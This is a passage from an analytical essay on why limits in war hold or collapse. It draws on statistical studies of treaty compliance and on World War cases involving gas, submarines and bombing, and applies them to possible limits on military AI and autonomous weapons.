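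James Morrow, whose formal models appeared in the previous section, also assembled the most detailed data. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, Morrow (2007) argues that a treaty restrains states when both sides have publicly accepted it and each expects the other to answer violations in kind. He expanded the study into a 2014 book, *Order within Anarchy*. Most of the figures below come from draft chapters he presented at New York University, in IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), and may differ slightly from those in the published book.

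The 2007 article covers 48 wars between states, from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow split each war into pairs of enemies and scored each side's conduct towards the other. In the First World War, eleven Allies faced four Central Powers, which gives 44 possible pairs, but he dropped pairs that never fought, such as the United States and Bulgaria. He also merged armies that fought under one command, so Portugal's conduct in that war counts as part of Britain's.

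Morrow and his assistants scored each side in nine areas: aerial bombing, ceasefires, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, conduct at sea, prisoners of war, declarations of war, and the wounded. They worked mainly from histories, rating the seriousness and the frequency of a side's violations from 1 to 4, and combined the two ratings into four levels. Full compliance means no reported violations, and high compliance means minor violations or infrequent major ones. Low compliance means frequent major violations, and noncompliance means major violations on such a scale that the side was ignoring the rule.

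The researchers had evidence for 947 scores, excluding those for declarations of war. Of these, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 32 per cent high compliance, 21 per cent low compliance and 6 per cent noncompliance. These figures probably overstate compliance, because people who commit atrocities try to hide them. Morrow counted a side as fully compliant, for example, if specialist histories didn't mention it using gas. Historians would find even less evidence of a breach that existed only in a drone's software.

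### Treaties and retaliation

Enemies usually behaved alike. In 1,066 comparisons, 580 scores matched the enemy's level exactly and only 76 differed from it by more than one level. This alone does not prove retaliation, because two armies in a vicious war might both behave badly without reacting to each other. Each side's conduct may also affect the other's, which makes a simple estimate of retaliation too high. Morrow therefore repeated the analysis, replacing the enemy's actual conduct with the conduct predicted from other facts about it, such as its form of government. The two sides' conduct was still correlated in all twelve versions that he reports in a technical supplement, Morrow (2016). The method assumes that those other facts affect a side's conduct only through the enemy's conduct, which is debatable, since an army might treat a dictatorship's soldiers worse out of contempt for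 the regime.

When both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, each responded roughly twice as strongly to the other's violations. In the raw figures, however, full compliance was only slightly more common where both had ratified (42 per cent) than elsewhere (39 per cent). Morrow's explanation is that the threat of stronger retaliation deters some violations but makes matters worse once deterrence has failed.

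A democracy's own ratification made a larger difference. Even if its enemy had not ratified a treaty, a democracy that had ratified it scored about 1.2 points better than one that had not, on the supplement's statistical scale, where moving from one level of compliance to the next takes about 1.3 to 1.5 points. For other states, ratifying alone made almost no difference. But among states that had not ratified, democracies scored about 0.7 points worse than non-democracies. Aerial bombing explains part of this gap, since democracies carried out most of the large campaigns and no treaty specifically on bombing was ever in force. Leaving bombing out shrinks the gap by about a third.

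These results give little support to the idea that a democracy's values alone will restrain it in war. They are also discouraging for military AI, because no state has ratified a treaty that specifically limits it. Signing a treaty without ratifying it had no significant effect on conduct, and endorsing the Political Declaration commits a state to even less than signing a treaty does. Morrow's data do not cover self-imposed limits such as Directive 3000.09, which may work differently because a government's own officials apply them every day.

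A side rarely kept to a rule while its enemy committed frequent major violations. When one did, it usually had little means of retaliating. North Korea, for example, could not respond in kind to the bombing of its cities. The clearest cases of deliberate restraint involve care for enemy wounded, which United Nations forces in Korea continued to provide although their opponents did not.

Retaliation tended to stay within the area of law that had been violated. A side's unusually bad treatment of prisoners, for example, did not generally lead its enemy to violate the rules on bombing or ceasefires. If this pattern holds for military AI, a breach of a limit on autonomous weapons would endanger that limit more than the rest of the law of war.

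### Who broke the rules

The kind of rule mattered more than anything else Morrow measured. States complied best with limits on chemical and biological weapons and worst with rules protecting civilians, a difference of about one level of compliance. Morrow explains the ranking by how many people can break each rule. Soldiers can't use gas unless their commanders issue it, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a civilian. The other side can also mistake a single soldier's violation for government policy and respond with retaliation that neither government wanted.

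By this reasoning, a limit on autonomy would last longer if only a headquarters could unlock a weapon's autonomous mode than if every drone operator could switch it on. In the second case, the limit would be more like the rules on prisoners, which armies often broke. Engineers could therefore make a limit easier or harder to keep by choosing who can switch on the autonomous mode.

Morrow's scores also distinguish violations by individuals from those that were probably or certainly state policy. There were 281 cases of each, but 57 of the 61 cases of noncompliance were state policy. The worst breaches in twentieth-century wars were therefore almost always chosen by people in authority rather than committed by soldiers nobody could control.

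This doesn't show whether the people in authority were civilians. Morrow's scale treats "central military and political authorities" as one group, so a violation that a cabinet ordered gets the same score as one that a general staff ordered without telling the cabinet. The 57 cases are evidence that top authorities often lose the will to keep a limit, but a historian would need the archives of each war to establish which of them made the decision.

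### Early violations and desperate states

In Morrow's estimates, the daily risk that a side will first break a rule is highest on the first day of a war. It falls by more than half within a month and to an eighth of its starting level within a year. The cumulative chance of a violation still rises, from about 15 per cent in the first month to more than 40 per cent after a year. Once one side has broken a rule, the other has about a five-in-six chance of doing so within five days.

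States that broke rules early often had little to fear from retaliation. When war broke out in 1914, France interned 45,000 German and Austro-Hungarian civilians. Far fewer French citizens lived in enemy territory, so the enemy could do less in return.

These findings contradict the common belief that desperation drives states to break rules. Morrow's model predicts the opposite, that winning states are more likely to break them, and he checked this against the nine cases in which a side began serious violations after at least a year of war. None of the violators was clearly winning, and only Serbia was clearly losing. In late 1915 it forced about 40,000 Austro-Hungarian prisoners to march with its retreating army across the Albanian mountains. In five cases, the violations began when the fighting was roughly even. The nine cases support neither the model nor the common belief, but they are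 too few to settle the matter.

In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006), Alexander Downes gives desperation a much larger role. He identifies two main causes of states adopting a policy of killing civilians, whether by bombing, starvation or massacre. One is the wish to seize and keep territory where the enemy's people live. The other is desperation in a long war of attrition with heavy losses, when leaders want to win while losing fewer of their own soldiers. Democracies adopted such policies too. Elected leaders have to answer to voters for casualties, which gives them a strong reason to shift the suffering onto enemy civilians.

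The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Morrow recorded the date of a side's first violation even if it was minor compared with what came later. An army that shoots some villagers in its first week and starts starving whole cities in its third year appears in his data as an early violator, while Downes is interested in the decision to starve the cities. Morrow also found that losing states, and states in more intense wars, committed more violations overall.

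Chemical weapons are an exception to the early pattern, and they may be the closest parallel to a limit on autonomous weapons. The risk of their first use rose until about a year into a war. This mainly reflects the First World War, in which armies introduced gas in 1915, and one war is thin evidence. But the delay makes sense, because a government has to develop and supply a new weapon before it can break a limit on using it. If autonomous weapons follow the same course, a limit that holds for the first months of a war may be more likely to be broken later.

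### Why the studies disagree about treaties

Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco (2006) came to a bleaker conclusion than Morrow. In *Covenants Without the Sword*, they examined all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that signatories of the Hague or Geneva Conventions intentionally killed fewer civilians than other states. The result was the same for democracies and for wars in which both sides had signed. States killed civilians for strategic reasons, when they expected it to force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production. Ethnic and religious differences between the enemies did not explain the killing.

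The two studies cover nearly the same wars, so the choice of period can't explain much of their disagreement, but they measure very different things. Morrow's main results combine eight areas of law, and compliance was worst in the treatment of civilians. Treaties might therefore protect prisoners or restrain the use of gas while doing little for civilians. Morrow also scores bombing separately, as an area in which no state had a treaty obligation. In a count of civilians deliberately killed, the victims of bombing are evidence against the effectiveness of the Hague and Geneva Conventions if the state that bombed them had signed.

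Neither study can fully separate a treaty's effect from the intentions of the states that join it. Suppose ten democracies are considering a ban, and six of them would never have used the weapon anyway. If only those six ratify, ratification will appear to prevent use completely, although it has changed nobody's behaviour. Morrow accepts part of this point, since he regards ratification as a signal of what a state intends to do. That signal can help an enemy decide whether to hold back, but it is much less useful for predicting what leaders will do once war has changed their minds.

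The treatment of prisoners in the Second World War shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a treaty. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's book, reports that about 4 per cent of Western prisoners in German camps died, compared with 57 per cent of Soviet prisoners. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the relevant treaties and the Soviet Union had not, which fits Morrow's theory. But the Nazis also regarded Slavs as racially inferior and were waging a war of extermination in the east, so Soviet ratification would probably not have saved most of those prisoners.

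Chilton adds that nearly every state has now joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions, so ratifying them no longer reveals much about a state's intentions. A new treaty on autonomous weapons would reveal more, particularly if governments joined it freely rather than under pressure. In *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, Chilton cites the limits of such observational studies as the reason for running an experiment.

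Outside pressure may also help explain when treaties work. In *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, Alyssa Prorok and Benjamin Appel (2014) studied the same period as Valentino and colleagues. They found that states that had ratified the conventions were more likely to spare civilians if they had relatively strong democratic allies, trading partners or fellow members of international organisations. Such partners can threaten to withdraw benefits, and Prorok and Appel expect democracies to be more willing to do so because they value the rule of law.

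This mechanism should matter most for a country that depends on foreign weapons or money. It is less likely to restrain the United States or China, which have no stronger democratic patron. The partner must also be able to detect the breach and care about the limit. A government that is dropping its own restrictions on autonomous weapons is unlikely to punish an ally for doing the same.

### Past attempts to control weapons

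*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth (2022) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compares weapons instead of wars. It covers attempts at control from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Scharre and Lamberth count an attempt as a success if it restrained what states built, deployed or used, even if a few states cheated or the restraint later ended.

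They argue that states first weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, but states have been much readier to give up gas because it is less useful. Military value also explains why the medieval ban on crossbows failed. Popes forbade their use against Christians in 1097 and 1139, but crossbows were widely used by the end of the twelfth century because they let a barely trained commoner kill an armoured knight.

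For a limit to work, states must want it, its wording must make clear what it forbids, armed forces must be able to obey it in battle, and each side must be able to see whether the other is complying. It also helps if few states need to agree. Japan's rulers, for example, kept guns scarce for some 250 years after a long civil war ended in 1603. They moved the gunsmiths to one city and paid them whether or not they made any guns. Only one government had to agree, and it faced no serious foreign challenge until American warships arrived in 1853.

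In wartime, complete bans have lasted better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, such as the rules on submarines and bombing made before the world wars. The United States and the Soviet Union kept more complicated agreements, but these involved only two states and covered building and deploying weapons in peacetime. This record suggests that a rule requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" is unlikely to survive a war, because neither side could easily tell when the other had broken it.

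Scharre and Lamberth also conclude that it makes little difference whether an agreement is legally binding, because states have broken treaties in wartime and kept informal understandings. Morrow's result for democracies suggests that it does make a difference. His evidence is stronger on this question because he compares states that ratified a rule with states that did not, while controlling for other differences. Scharre and Lamberth compare different weapons, whose military value varies as much as their legal status. But Morrow studied only treaties and draft treaties, so he can't say whether an informal limit on the same weapon would have worked as well.

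Their method has other weaknesses. They do not score the conditions numerically, so it is easy to infer a weapon's military value from whether states gave it up. Any ban that collapses can then be explained afterwards by saying the weapon was too useful. Success can also be temporary. They count the ban on anti-personnel landmines as largely successful, but several states bordering Russia have since withdrawn from it. They include limits on building weapons, which Morrow's data leave out, but they mostly treat each state as a single decision-maker, so their comparison can't show whether politicians or officers ended a limit.

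### Which limits on military AI might last

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) applies these conditions to military AI. Its assessments of the possible limits differ considerably, though it does not rank them.

| Possible limit | How other states could check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on all military AI | No practical method | AI is too broad to define, so this would be like banning industrial technology in the nineteenth century |
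| A ban on all small armed drones, with or without AI | Observing their size and payload | It would also ban drones that people steer |
| Rules for how autonomous ships behave near other vessels | Watching the ships | A software update could quickly change their behaviour |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command | Probably none | An adversary could not see inside the system |
| Inspection of weapons software | Visits or continuous monitoring | Inspectors might learn a weapon's weaknesses, and the owner could change the software after they left |
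| Control of the advanced chips used to train AI | Tracking chips and their manufacture | Others can copy a trained model and run it on much less hardware |

The proposed ban on small drones avoids the problem of verifying software by prohibiting something an enemy can see. Cold War negotiators did the same when they banned whole classes of missile instead of only those carrying nuclear warheads. But a military gives up much more by keeping such a limit. The war in Ukraine has since made small armed drones essential to both armies, so the proposal now badly fails the test of military value.

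Lamberth and Scharre are most hopeful about rules for autonomous ships. They suggest modelling these rules on the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on preventing incidents at sea, and count them among the "low hanging fruit" that states could agree on soon. Navies would give up little by following such rules, which might prevent an accidental clash from starting a war. But rules for avoiding incidents would no longer restrain two navies that were already fighting each other.

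Controlling chips is the only option in the table aimed mainly at developing AI rather than using it. Lamberth and Scharre favour it because training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, and a few countries dominate the equipment for making them. The United States took this approach in October 2022 when it restricted chip exports to China. Such controls are limits that one state imposes on another. They might delay an enemy's autonomous weapons, but they don't commit Washington to any restraint or give American leaders a reason to keep a limit on their own weapons.

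## Submarines, bombing and gas in the two world wars

Government archives sometimes show whether an order came from a cabinet or an admiral, which Morrow's scores can't show. The two world wars tested limits on submarines, bombers and poison gas, all fairly new weapons at the time. Historians have read many of the memoranda in which officials argued over these limits, so we often know who pressed to break one, who decided, and what they expected to gain.

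### Gas at Ypres

At The Hague in 1899, the main European powers agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The Hague rules on land warfare also forbade poison. The German army looked for ways around the wording on projectiles. In October 1914 it fired shells that held shrapnel as well as an irritant, so that gas was not their only purpose. The chemist Fritz Haber then proposed releasing chlorine from cylinders and letting the wind carry it. This avoided the ban on gas projectiles but ignored the separate rule against poison.

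Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the general staff, approved the plan, and the civilian government seems to have had little say. Some of Falkenhayn's commanders disliked it. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who led an army in France, warned that the enemy would copy the weapon and gain more from it, because the wind on the Western Front usually blew from the west. Falkenhayn seems to have expected only a useful trial and a distraction from troop movements to the east.

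On 22 April 1915, German chlorine opened a gap several miles wide in the Allied line near the Belgian town of Ypres, but the Germans had too few reserves nearby to exploit it. British troops released their own chlorine that September, as Rupprecht had warned, so Germany had given up a limit for an advantage that lasted five months. Both sides used gas until the end of the war. Langworth (2013), a defender of Winston Churchill's record on gas, attributes only about 4 per cent of combat casualties to it.

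### Germany's submarine decision of January 1917

By long custom, a warship had to stop and search a merchant ship before seizing it. If the warship needed to sink the ship, it first had to take the crew aboard. These "cruiser rules" suited surface warships, but a submarine had no room for prisoners and no spare sailors to man a captured ship. A merchant ship with a single gun could also sink a surfaced submarine.

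Germany tried sinking ships without warning in 1915 and again in early 1916, but backed down each time after American protests. In May 1916 it promised Washington that its submarines would follow the rules, but reserved the right to reconsider if the United States did not make Britain obey international law too. Britain was blockading Germany with surface ships, and the German Health Office attributed 730,000 deaths over the whole war to this blockade, according to Herwig's *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*.

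Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the naval staff, led the effort to break the promise. In a memorandum of 22 December, Holtzendorff (1916) told Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, the head of the army, that unrestricted submarine warfare would force Britain to sue for peace within five months. He estimated that 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain, including about 3 million tons from neutral countries. Submarines would sink 600,000 tons a month, and fear would keep two-fifths of the neutral ships away. The loss over five months would be

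(5 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 3) = 4.2 million tons,

or 39 per cent of the total. Submarines that kept to the rules would sink only 400,000 tons a month and would not frighten the neutrals. That would cost Britain 2 million tons in five months, which Holtzendorff put at about 18 per cent and thought too little to force a surrender.

Holtzendorff had less precise support for the last step in his argument, from lost ships to a British surrender. His staff included grain merchants, a banker and an economics professor. As Herwig explains, they believed that Britain lacked the officials and the public discipline to ration food, and that convoys would only give the submarines more targets. Holtzendorff accepted that the campaign would probably bring the United States into the war, but thought this would hardly matter because there would be no ships to carry American troops to Europe.

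Several civilians saw the danger. In a secret memorandum of February 1916, described in The Spectator (1917), the treasury secretary Karl Helfferich warned that submarine attacks would probably force America to fight. He thought American entry might hurt Germany more than the submarines could hurt Britain. He attacked the navy's statistics three more times that year, and the sociologist Max Weber lobbied members of parliament. But Herwig points out that even the fiercest opponents argued about tonnage and grain, on terms the navy had set. In Feaver's terms, the navy was the agent, and it had supplied most of the information that its civilian principals used to judge it.

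The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had resisted for most of 1916, but he had no authority over the army or navy, which answered directly to Kaiser Wilhelm II. Hindenburg and his deputy Erich Ludendorff, both popular heroes, sided with the navy. Elected civilians were also pressing to drop the limit. In October 1916 a majority in parliament had told the chancellor to rely on the supreme command's judgement and promised to support an unrestricted campaign.

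The Kaiser approved unrestricted submarine warfare at his headquarters at Pless on 9 January 1917. The day before, Hindenburg had said that the army expected war with America and that "the situation cannot get any worse". Bethmann, the chancellor, gave way, mainly because Holtzendorff promised victory before the next harvest. Admiral Reinhard Scheer, in a memoir reproduced by War Times Journal, wrote that the chancellor "acquiesced". Three weeks later Bethmann defended the policy in parliament. He did not resign, but Ludendorff helped to force him out in July.

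Holtzendorff forecast the sinkings accurately but misjudged how the British and American governments would respond. The submarines sank an average of 629,862 tons a month in the first four months and 506,069 in the next two, which makes about 3 million tons in the first five months, as he had predicted. In April the head of the British navy, John Jellicoe, told an American admiral that he could see no solution. But Britain controlled its food supply, grew more grain and began sailing merchant ships in convoys, which greatly reduced the losses. The United States declared war on 6 April, and about two million American soldiers reached France before the armistice.

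Stibbe (2009), in *Germany's 'last card'*, calls the decision arguably the turning point of the war. It is hard to classify as a failure of control or of will. Bethmann wanted to keep the promise but could not make the armed forces keep it. Yet he had a year of warnings from his own ministers, and he gave the decision civilian approval when he could have resigned in protest. The Kaiser had the power to refuse but sided with the officers. All of them believed that Germany would lose a long war, so the case fits Downes's argument about desperation better than Morrow's finding that most violations come early.

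### The London Protocol and the American order of 1941

After the First World War, Britain proposed abolishing submarines, but the other naval powers refused. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes read out a report in which American advisers predicted that the public's sense of fair play would bring about "the downfall of the administration" that tried to allow unlimited submarine warfare. The conference drafted a treaty to make submarines obey the cruiser rules, but France would not ratify it, and it never took effect. Mallison and Mallison's *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II* recounts that when an Italian delegate asked for a definition of a merchant ship, the American senator Elihu Root replied that everyone understood the term.

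The same powers wrote the rule into a naval treaty in 1930 and restated it in 1936 in the London Submarine Protocol, which has no expiry date. Under the Protocol, a submarine may not sink a merchant ship until it has put the passengers and crew in a place of safety. Lifeboats count as a place of safety only if the weather is calm enough and land or another ship is near. The only exceptions are ships that persistently refuse to stop or actively resist a search. Britain, the United States, France, Italy and Japan signed the Protocol, and Germany joined soon afterwards. It has 53 parties, according to lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936).

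This limit was clear, binding and widely accepted, but submarines could hardly obey it in battle. It gave armed merchant ships the same protection as unarmed ones. Hyman Rickover, then a junior American naval officer, predicted in 1935 that navies would abandon the rule for this reason. Holland notes in the review *Execute Against Japan* that politicians and diplomats had represented the United States in most of the negotiations, with naval officers conspicuously absent.

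The German navy wrote the Protocol into its regulations, and Adolf Hitler at first held the submarines back because he hoped Britain would make peace. On the first day of the war with Britain, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia*, apparently mistaking it for an armed ship, and Hitler then forbade attacks on liners. On 1 October 1939 the British Admiralty announced that it had told merchant ships to ram submarines if they could. By 17 October Germany had ordered its crews to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning, so its restraint lasted about six weeks. In May 1940 the Admiralty announced its own order to sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway.

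The American decision is the clearest case of officers acting without civilians. Joel Holwitt, a submarine officer and historian, reconstructs it from naval archives in *Execute Against Japan* (2009). He shows that American naval planners expected to defeat Japan by cutting off its imports. By late 1940 they didn't have enough surface ships in the western Pacific for a blockade, so submarines were the obvious substitute.

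HistoryNet's review of the book, *Execute Against Japan*, describes how Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, and his planner Richmond Kelly Turner changed the policy. A December 1940 war plan let fleet commanders close parts of the ocean to merchant ships, but only allowed them to capture ships that entered. In February 1941 Stark told Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the fleet in Asia, to assume that Japan's military controlled all shipping in those areas. By September Stark and Turner had decided to order unrestricted warfare as soon as war began, without waiting for a Japanese violation to justify it. On 27 November Stark told Hart to expect the order.

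Meanwhile, in a radio address in May 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt publicly defended the freedom of the seas and condemned unrestricted submarine warfare. The navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers, also rejected a Naval War College proposal to adopt it against Japan, but Stark kept the proposal. According to Wisecup (2010), in a review of *Execute Against Japan*, Stark knew the State Department would never consent, so he decided not to ask before the United States was at war.

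Stark's order went out at 5:52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began. It read, "Execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". Holwitt found no record that Stark or Turner had discussed it with Roosevelt or the navy secretary, and he describes the decision as "almost entirely divorced from the civilian chain of command". He also thinks Hart issued a similar order earlier, but HistoryNet's reviewer, who checked the message form and the fleet's war diary, concluded that Hart had waited for Stark's order.

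The reviewer is less sure that Roosevelt knew nothing. The president followed small details of naval business and liked to be able to deny things, so the lack of a document proves little. Holland adds that Stark met Roosevelt briefly that afternoon and may have mentioned the order. Twenty years later, a senior naval officer recalled getting Roosevelt's permission after the order had gone out, according to Starrett's *Whatever Sinks Your Boat*. Even if all this is true, the navy had planned for months to break a treaty and gave the president at most a few minutes to object.

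Civilians then had more than three and a half years to restore the limit, and they never did. They may not have controlled the decision, but they soon stopped wanting the rule. After Pearl Harbor, the public did not punish the administration, though the advisers of 1922 had predicted it would. The order had little to do with reciprocity, because officials in Washington probably did not know that a Japanese submarine had sunk an American merchant ship, the *Cynthia Olson*, within minutes of the attack.

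The campaign achieved far more than its planners expected. American submarines sank 1,113 merchant ships, totalling about 4.8 million tons, when Japan had started the war with 6.3 million. By early 1945 almost no oil from Southeast Asia was reaching Japan, and hunger and related diseases killed many Japanese soldiers and civilians. The submarine force, including its staff ashore, made up only 1.6 per cent of the navy's personnel. Holwitt thinks the United States would eventually have dropped the limit even if Stark had not done so on the first day, because the older rules would have left most of Japan's trade untouched.

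Nobody replaced the old limit with a new one. The navy reissued its legal instructions in April 1944 and still told submariners to obey the rule they had been breaking since 1941. When Slade Cutter, a submarine captain, asked Vice Admiral Charles Lockwood whether to keep sinking small fishing boats, Lockwood told him to "let your conscience be your guide". Cutter stopped sinking them, but other captains continued.

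In January 1943 another captain, Dudley Morton, ordered his crew to fire on survivors of a sunken Japanese transport, the *Buyo Maru*, and their lifeboats. He reasoned that soldiers who reached the shore would kill Americans. Many of the men were Indian prisoners of war. The sinking and its aftermath killed 195 Indians and 87 Japanese, though not all by gunfire. The navy never censured Morton. Holwitt blames the lack of guidance as well as Morton, who had taken the reasoning behind the navy's orders and applied it to people in the water.

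After the war, the judges at Nuremberg found that Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had broken the Protocol. They did not count this towards his sentence, citing the British order of May 1940 and a statement by the American admiral Chester Nimitz that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare from its first day in the war. The Protocol is still legally in force, even though its parties stopped observing it during the war.

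### How Britain and Germany came to bomb cities

Roosevelt had no treaty on bombing to rely on, so on 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, he asked the European powers to promise not to bomb civilians or undefended cities as long as their opponents also refrained. Britain, France and Germany agreed within days, although German aircraft were already bombing Polish towns. In the west, the promise largely held for eight months. British bombers attacked warships and dropped leaflets over Germany. Restraint suited the British government because it expected German raids to do more damage than its own.

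The first large step came in May 1940, when Germany invaded France and the Low Countries. On 14 May German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, killing nearly 900 people. The next day, the British War Cabinet allowed attacks on oil plants and railways in Germany's industrial Ruhr region, which the Royal Air Force had long wanted to bomb. These were military targets, but crews flying at night often missed them and hit houses.

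That summer Hitler forbade attacks on London without his permission. On the night of 24 August, German crews bombed it, apparently because they were lost. Churchill, by then prime minister, had Berlin bombed the following night. After several more British raids, Hitler promised revenge in a speech, and on 7 September his air force began the mass bombing of London. German commanders also hoped the attacks would draw British fighters into battle, so the August mistake hastened the escalation but was not its only cause.

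British ministers then widened the list of acceptable targets. In December 1940, a month after Germany bombed Coventry, the War Cabinet approved a raid on the centre of Mannheim. A study in August 1941 found that only one in three crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. In February 1942, ministers approved a directive that made "the morale of the enemy civil population" a main target, rather than giving up night bombing.

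A confident forecast supported this policy too. In March 1942 Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, calculated that bombing could drive about a third of Germany's population from their homes and that this would break the nation's spirit. Henry Tizard, another government scientist, thought the damage estimate was several times too high. By the end of the war, Allied bombing had killed several hundred thousand German civilians, and German bombing had killed about 60,000 British civilians. German morale never collapsed as Cherwell had predicted, and German arms production rose until the middle of 1944.

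Civilians remained in control throughout these steps. The airmen pressed for more freedom, but the War Cabinet and Hitler made the main decisions and knew broadly what they were allowing. British ministers kept insisting in Parliament that their bombers aimed at military targets, even after they had abandoned most of that limit in practice. Roosevelt's condition of reciprocity also made the promise fragile, because bombing was so inaccurate that neither side could easily tell a mistake from a violation, and each could say that the other had started it.

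### Gas in the Second World War

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but not its production or storage. Britain and France reserved the right to retaliate with it. The United States signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until the 1970s, so its wartime restraint was self-imposed. Roosevelt stated the policy most clearly in June 1943, when he promised that the United States would never use gas unless its enemies did so first, and threatened to retaliate in kind if they did.

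In the summer of 1940, when Britain feared a German invasion, it came close to using gas first. The head of the army, General John Dill, proposed spraying gas on German troops as they landed. The Herald recounts that Dill's own officers objected. The director of home defence warned that Britain would lose the moral advantage of keeping its word and suffer severe retaliation. Another general, Henderson, wrote that some of them would begin to wonder "whether it really mattered which side won". Churchill supported Dill, but the invasion never came. In October the Air Staff began planning to use gas only in retaliation, according to the Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air* (1940).

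Churchill returned to the idea in July 1944, after German flying bombs had killed more than 2,700 people in Britain in a few weeks. He expected larger rockets to follow, and in a minute of 6 July he asked the chiefs of staff to study using gas on Germany. Langworth quotes him as saying that it was "absurd to consider morality on this topic", because everybody had used gas in the previous war. Churchill also cited the collapse of the limit on bombing as an argument for using gas, saying that people had once thought it forbidden to bomb open cities and "now everybody does it as a matter of course".

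Churchill was prepared to use gas only if it was a matter of life or death for Britain or would shorten the war by a year. Walzer's exception for a supreme emergency might cover the first condition, but it would not cover the second, since the Allies were winning by July 1944.

The chiefs of staff received the planners' report on 26 July. It advised against starting gas warfare, solely for military reasons. Langworth writes that the military also doubted whether the mainly non-lethal gas Churchill had in mind would be decisive. Churchill replied on 29 July that the report did not convince him, but he could not "make head against the parsons and the warriors at the same time". He wanted to reconsider the question "when things get worse", and he never ordered an attack.

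In this case officers restrained a civilian, but they did not refuse an order. Churchill could probably have pressed his cabinet to overrule the chiefs, as he had overruled officers on other matters, but he chose not to. The chiefs' advice also protected the limit only as long as gas offered too little military advantage. If the planners had found that gas would shorten the war by a year, the same report would have supported using it.

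In *Churchill and Gas*, Lewis (2013), a British member of parliament who has studied military planning in the 1940s, argues that the Geneva Protocol and any moral taboo had almost no effect, and that mutual fear of retaliation kept gas off the battlefield. He rightly stresses that the 1944 report contains no moral arguments. But Churchill had dismissed such arguments when he commissioned it, so their absence doesn't tell us what the chiefs believed. The officers of 1940 did object on moral grounds, and Churchill named the parsons as well as the warriors among the obstacles. He may have meant only that a public row with the churches would be troublesome, but a taboo can still restrain a leader in that way even if he doesn't share it.

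Germany also held back from using gas, although it had secretly made thousands of tons of tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than anything the Allies had. Hitler's advisers reportedly believed that the Allies probably had nerve agents too. If they did believe this, their mistake helped to keep Germany from using gas.

The hardest test of the American pledge came in 1945, when Japan had little ability to retaliate. In May, General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, raised the idea of using gas against the last Japanese defenders on outlying islands. Harry Truman, who had succeeded Roosevelt in April, never withdrew the pledge. The United States did not use gas, even though it dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities that August.

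### Legro's explanation

Britain and Germany kept to their limit on gas but not to those on submarines and bombing, though the same leaders were fighting the same war. In *Cooperation under Fire*, the political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1995) argues that the culture of each military service, meaning its beliefs and customs about how to fight, largely decided which limits its government wanted to keep. He rejects both the balance of power and international norms as the main explanation.

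Wikisum's *Legro*, a set of anonymous student notes on an article he published in 1994, explains why accidents matter in his theory. Every war produces incidents that look like violations. A service that already wants to fight in the forbidden way treats an incident as a reason to escalate, while one that doesn't looks for reasons to excuse the enemy.

Britain's air force believed in bombing an enemy's homeland, so Britain quickly raided Berlin after German bombs fell on London by mistake in August 1940. The German air force preferred to support the army, and Hitler had ignored similar British mistakes. Britain was more restrained at sea. The Royal Navy saw submarines mainly as a way to gather intelligence and hunt other submarines, so Britain did not answer an early German violation in kind. Neither side's forces had much use for gas. In the British Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Chemical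 Warfare* (1941), the Naval Staff saw no need for gas in battles between ships and advised against releasing clouds of it from ships at targets on shore.

Two rival explanations cover the same events. If fear of retaliation preserves limits, they should hold when the enemy can answer a violation in an equally painful way. If a moral taboo preserves them, they should hold when people find the weapon abhorrent, whether or not the enemy can retaliate. The table compares all three explanations with what happened, including two American cases outside the Anglo-German war.

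| Limit | Outcome | Fear of retaliation | Moral taboo | Military culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German submarines, 1939 | Collapsed in about six weeks | Fits, because Britain depended far more on shipping | Does not fit | Fits, because the crews had trained to attack trade |
| American submarines, 1941 | Collapsed on the first day | Fits, because Japan depended far more on shipping | Does not fit | Fits the planners but not the submariners |
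| British and German bombing of cities, 1940 | Collapsed step by step | Fits poorly, because both sides had large cities to lose | Does not fit | Fits Britain better than Germany |
| Gas between Britain and Germany | Held | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| American gas against Japan, 1945 | Held | Fits poorly, because Japan could do little in return | Fits | Unclear, because Marshall was open to using it |

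The American submarine order is a difficult case for Legro. American submariners had trained to fight warships. Their commanders had learned to be cautious around merchant ships, and some believed that other navies might treat them as pirates if they sank one without warning. Richard Voge, who commanded a submarine in 1941, found the order as startling as the Japanese attack. A theory based on the submariners' culture would have predicted restraint. Legro could reply that the war planners, who had wanted to strangle Japan's trade for decades, had a different culture. But then an analyst must know in advance which group will win the argument, and a reviewer of Legro's book noted that it leaves open whose preferences matter.

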